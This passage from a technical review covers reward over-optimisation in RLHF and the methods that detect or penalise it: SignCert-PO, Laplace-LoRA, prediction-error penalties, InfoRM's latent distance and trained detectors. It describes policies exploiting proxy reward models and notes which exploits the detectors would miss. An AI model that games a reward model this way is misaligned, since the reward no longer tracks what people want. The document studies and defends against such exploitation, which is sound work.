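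SignCert-PO shrinks or reverses every update, so it might only have slowed the policy. Ono and colleagues checked this on TL;DR by plotting gold reward against KL divergence. With ordinary training, gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell. SignCert-PO's final gold reward was higher than that peak, so stopping ordinary training at that point would not have matched it. At equal divergence, the proxy also ranked the policy's answers more accurately under SignCert-PO. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, but fell towards 50% under ordinary training.

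This is good evidence for the second claim, but SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty. The gold reward collapsed under both methods with a KL coefficient of 0.001, while SignCert-PO did better with 0.005 or 0.01.

The evidence for the first claim is more limited. Before policy training, the proxy and gold models were more likely to place an answer on the same side of the group average if its Δ was larger. Δ also predicted whether an answer's sign would stay the same under random changes to all the reward model's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.72, and this relation stayed stable during training. A ranking that withstands such changes is robust but can still be wrong.

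The gains were largest when the proxy was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and they shrank as it was trained on more. This is consistent with the method correcting errors that come from limited data.

### Laplace-LoRA and best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to compare methods at equal KL divergence. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n depends only on picking the top answer of n under some ranking without ties, so it gives the same value with or without an uncertainty penalty. However, even an uninformative penalty could help at large n. If choosing the highest proxy reward lowers the gold reward, adding random noise to the score weakens the selection and undoes some of the harm. Noise is unlikely to raise the gold reward much above the plain reward model's peak at a smaller n, so that peak is a more demanding benchmark than the plain model's result at the same n.

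Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to this problem. They first fine-tuned a reward model with a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way, then fitted a Gaussian posterior over the adapter's weights. To get the variance of a reward, they treat the network as linear close to its trained weights:

Λ = (∇r)ᵀ Σ (∇r),

where Σ is the posterior covariance and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter's weights. For a linear head alone, ∇r is the embedding z, which gives back the last-layer formula. Including the adapter lets uncertainty about the representation count too, and the trained scores stay as they are. The drawback is that each answer needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient.

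They tried two penalties, r − k√Λ and r − kΛ, where Λ is the variance of the reward and k sets the strength. The unknown shift in rewards affects the two differently. Suppose two answers to a prompt have variances of 0 and 1, and uncertainty about the shift adds 9 to both. The variances become 9 and 10, which still differ by 1, so the variance penalty ranks the answers as it would without the shift. The standard deviations become 3 and 3.16, so the standard deviation penalty separates the answers by only 0.16k instead of k.

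The proxy had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences supplied its labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which allows a nominal KL divergence of up to 8.4. When the plain proxy chose the best of n answers, their gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties gave considerably better gold rewards, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low divergence. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved it further.

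The improvement in gold reward is better evidence that the uncertainty estimates work as intended than the growth of the penalty with n, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that they do. In a linear model, moving along the head's weights raises both the reward and its standard deviation, so answers selected for high reward would tend to be more uncertain even if they deserved that reward. The paper's conclusion extends the improvement to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but it presents results only for best-of-n.

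In one example of extreme over-optimisation, a policy trained for a long time with reinforcement learning against a proxy answered a question about charitable companies with an endless chain of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. Text this strange should be easy to detect, so detecting it would be little evidence that a method can catch subtler errors.

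### Prediction error on the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a simpler measure of unfamiliarity. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict the activations of one layer of a frozen reward model. The prediction error should be low for ordinary answers and higher for strange ones. The method subtracts this error from the reward, whereas curiosity methods in reinforcement learning reward such errors to encourage exploration. The method needs neither preference labels nor the reward model's training data.

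They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

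| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Low prediction error alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

With the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was higher on all three datasets. The peaks rose too, which would probably not happen if the penalty only weakened the selection with noise. In an ablation that supports this, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. At a weight of 0.8, the penalty then raised final GSM8K accuracy from 71.2% to 74.9% but lowered the peak from 78.9% to 78.1%. With the reward model's features, the final accuracy was 81.0% and the peak 82.1%. The frozen activations therefore contained information about which high-scoring answers to avoid.

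It is less clear that this information was about the reward model's errors. On two of the three datasets, the best rule was to ignore the reward and choose the answer with the lowest prediction error. That rule favours typical answers, which probably finish their reasoning and state a result in the usual form. It would favour them whichever reward model it was meant to correct. The rule seems less promising for open-ended requests, where the best answer may be unusual.

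Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear case. Under strong conditions on the networks, best-of-n with the penalty achieves higher true reward than plain best-of-n, and the gap grows at least as fast as √log n.

### A latent space trained to expose exploitation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) returns to the third view, that the network needs special training. Its reward model, InfoRM, maps each text to a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector s, and a small network computes the reward from s. Training maximises

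log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − β · KL(p(s | text) ‖ standard Gaussian),

where the second term covers both answers in the pair. The divergence is zero if s ignores the text and grows as s encodes more of it. Any detail therefore has to earn its place by helping to predict preferences. This design is known as an information bottleneck.

The paper computes the Mahalanobis distance from each answer's latent vector to the latent vectors of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled which answers exploited the reward model, using a list of known symptoms that included excessive caution, off-target replies, and verbose or repetitive text. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the labelled answers were much further away than other answers from the same trained policy. This is stronger support for the first claim than a curve over training steps, because it shows that the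 distance distinguishes between individual answers.

The paper also defines a measure for the whole policy, the Mahalanobis outlier probability. If the original latent vectors are Gaussian in k dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives the distance that only 1% of the original answers would exceed, and the measure is the share of the new policy's answers beyond it. For ordinary reward models, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Because it measures movement away from the original answers, a policy that improved in an unusual way could also raise it.

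The most relevant result for frozen networks is that outliers in a standard reward model's embeddings were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploitation. The paper concludes that its measure and penalty apply only to InfoRM's latent space. The comparison relies on two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which preserve local neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances, so it does not precisely measure how well a distance in ordinary embeddings would work.

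The number of dimensions, k, may explain the difference. For Gaussian vectors, the squared distance of an ordinary answer has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). If exploitation adds 100 to the squared distance, an exploited answer is only about one standard deviation above the mean when k = 4,096 (standard deviation about 90), but about six above it when k = 128 (standard deviation 16). Removing irrelevant directions can therefore make exploitation easier to see, though feature collapse is a danger if training removes relevant ones.

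The same numbers can reconcile this negative result with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that their measure rose on an ordinary reward model. With k = 4,096, an answer that exploits the reward model would have a larger distance than an ordinary answer only 78% of the time. But if half of 500 answers exploited the model, the average distance would rise by 50, or about 12 standard errors. Ordinary embeddings could therefore reveal exploitation across a batch but be poor at identifying which answers are responsible. Engineers might also train a bottleneck on frozen embeddings and use it only to measure distance, but in the paper the bottleneck is trained as part of the reward model.

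The policy is trained on the reward minus a multiple of the distance. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those from InfoRM without this penalty by 39.2% to 16.3% on requests that test harmlessness, but only by 28.2% to 24.2% on requests for help. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, the margins were 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness and 57.0% to 13.0% on help. These comparisons were not at equal KL divergence, so the KL-penalised policy may simply have moved less from its starting point.

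InfoRM also outperformed ordinary reward models, but it was already 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench. GPT-4 both identified the exploitation and graded the policies, so any form of exploitation that GPT-4 fails to detect or rates highly would not show up in the results.

### Detectors trained on labelled exploitation

A developer who can recognise exploitation could label some examples and train a detector on a frozen reward model's activations, as proponents of the second view recommend. Labels like those GPT-4 produced in the InfoRM experiments would be suitable. Training on labels can bring out information that a simple distance would probably miss. For example, the detectors in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* detected rewordings that had reversed a preference.

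However, the share of flagged answers that are actually exploited would change during training. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exploited answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 1% of answers are exploited early in training, only about 15% of flagged answers are exploited. If half are exploited later, that share rises to about 95%. With a fixed threshold, most of the answers discarded at the start would be good ones, and a developer would need fresh labels to know when to change the threshold.

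Labels also cover only the forms of exploitation already noticed. A detector trained on over-cautious and repetitive answers may miss a policy that learns to invent convincing references. Using the detector as a penalty would push the policy towards exploits the detector misses.

### Shared errors and the choice of gold reward

The source of the proxy's errors determines whether these experiments answer the sceptics of the fourth view. A proxy trained on the gold reward's own labels, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, can't inherit a systematic bias from hurried raters.

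| Experiment | Gold reward | Gold reward labelled the proxy's data? | Compared at equal KL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO, synthetic | 13B reward model | Yes, with 30% noise | Curves given, but AdvPO stayed at low KL |
| AdvPO, human labels | GPT-4 and human votes | No | No |
| SignCert-PO | 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7B reward model | Yes | Yes, by best-of-n |
| Prediction error | Correct final answers | No | Yes, by best-of-n |
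| InfoRM | GPT-4 | No | No |

Only the prediction-error experiment combines an independent gold reward with comparisons at equal KL divergence. Its reward model learned general preferences, which can favour the wrong style, while its gold reward measured correctness. Uncertainty helped there, so the fourth view is wrong that uncertainty misses every error of this kind. But the uncertainty measure in that experiment compares answers with the policy's ordinary output and doesn't depend on how well the preference data determine the reward.

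InfoRM's distance works in the same way, so both methods may catch errors that all plausible models share. In the example of the hurried raters, suppose the original policy's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of one unit. An answer five units longer than average has a squared distance of 25 from them, so it stands out. A Laplace approximation would give it a margin of 10 over an average answer, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it would seem a safe choice. InfoRM's policies wrote shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model, and the distance penalty shortened them further. The long answers were unlike the original ones, even though the reward model's uncertainty about length had not increased.

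This protection is similar to that of a KL penalty, and it discourages good changes in the same way. It fails when exploitation stays within the ordinary range, for example when an answer is only one unit longer than average.

The distance is also unlikely to flag the spread of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. AdvPO compares average embeddings, so in principle it would penalise such a shift, but the penalty would probably be small. M is large in directions where the training data contain many varied answers, and lists were common in those data.
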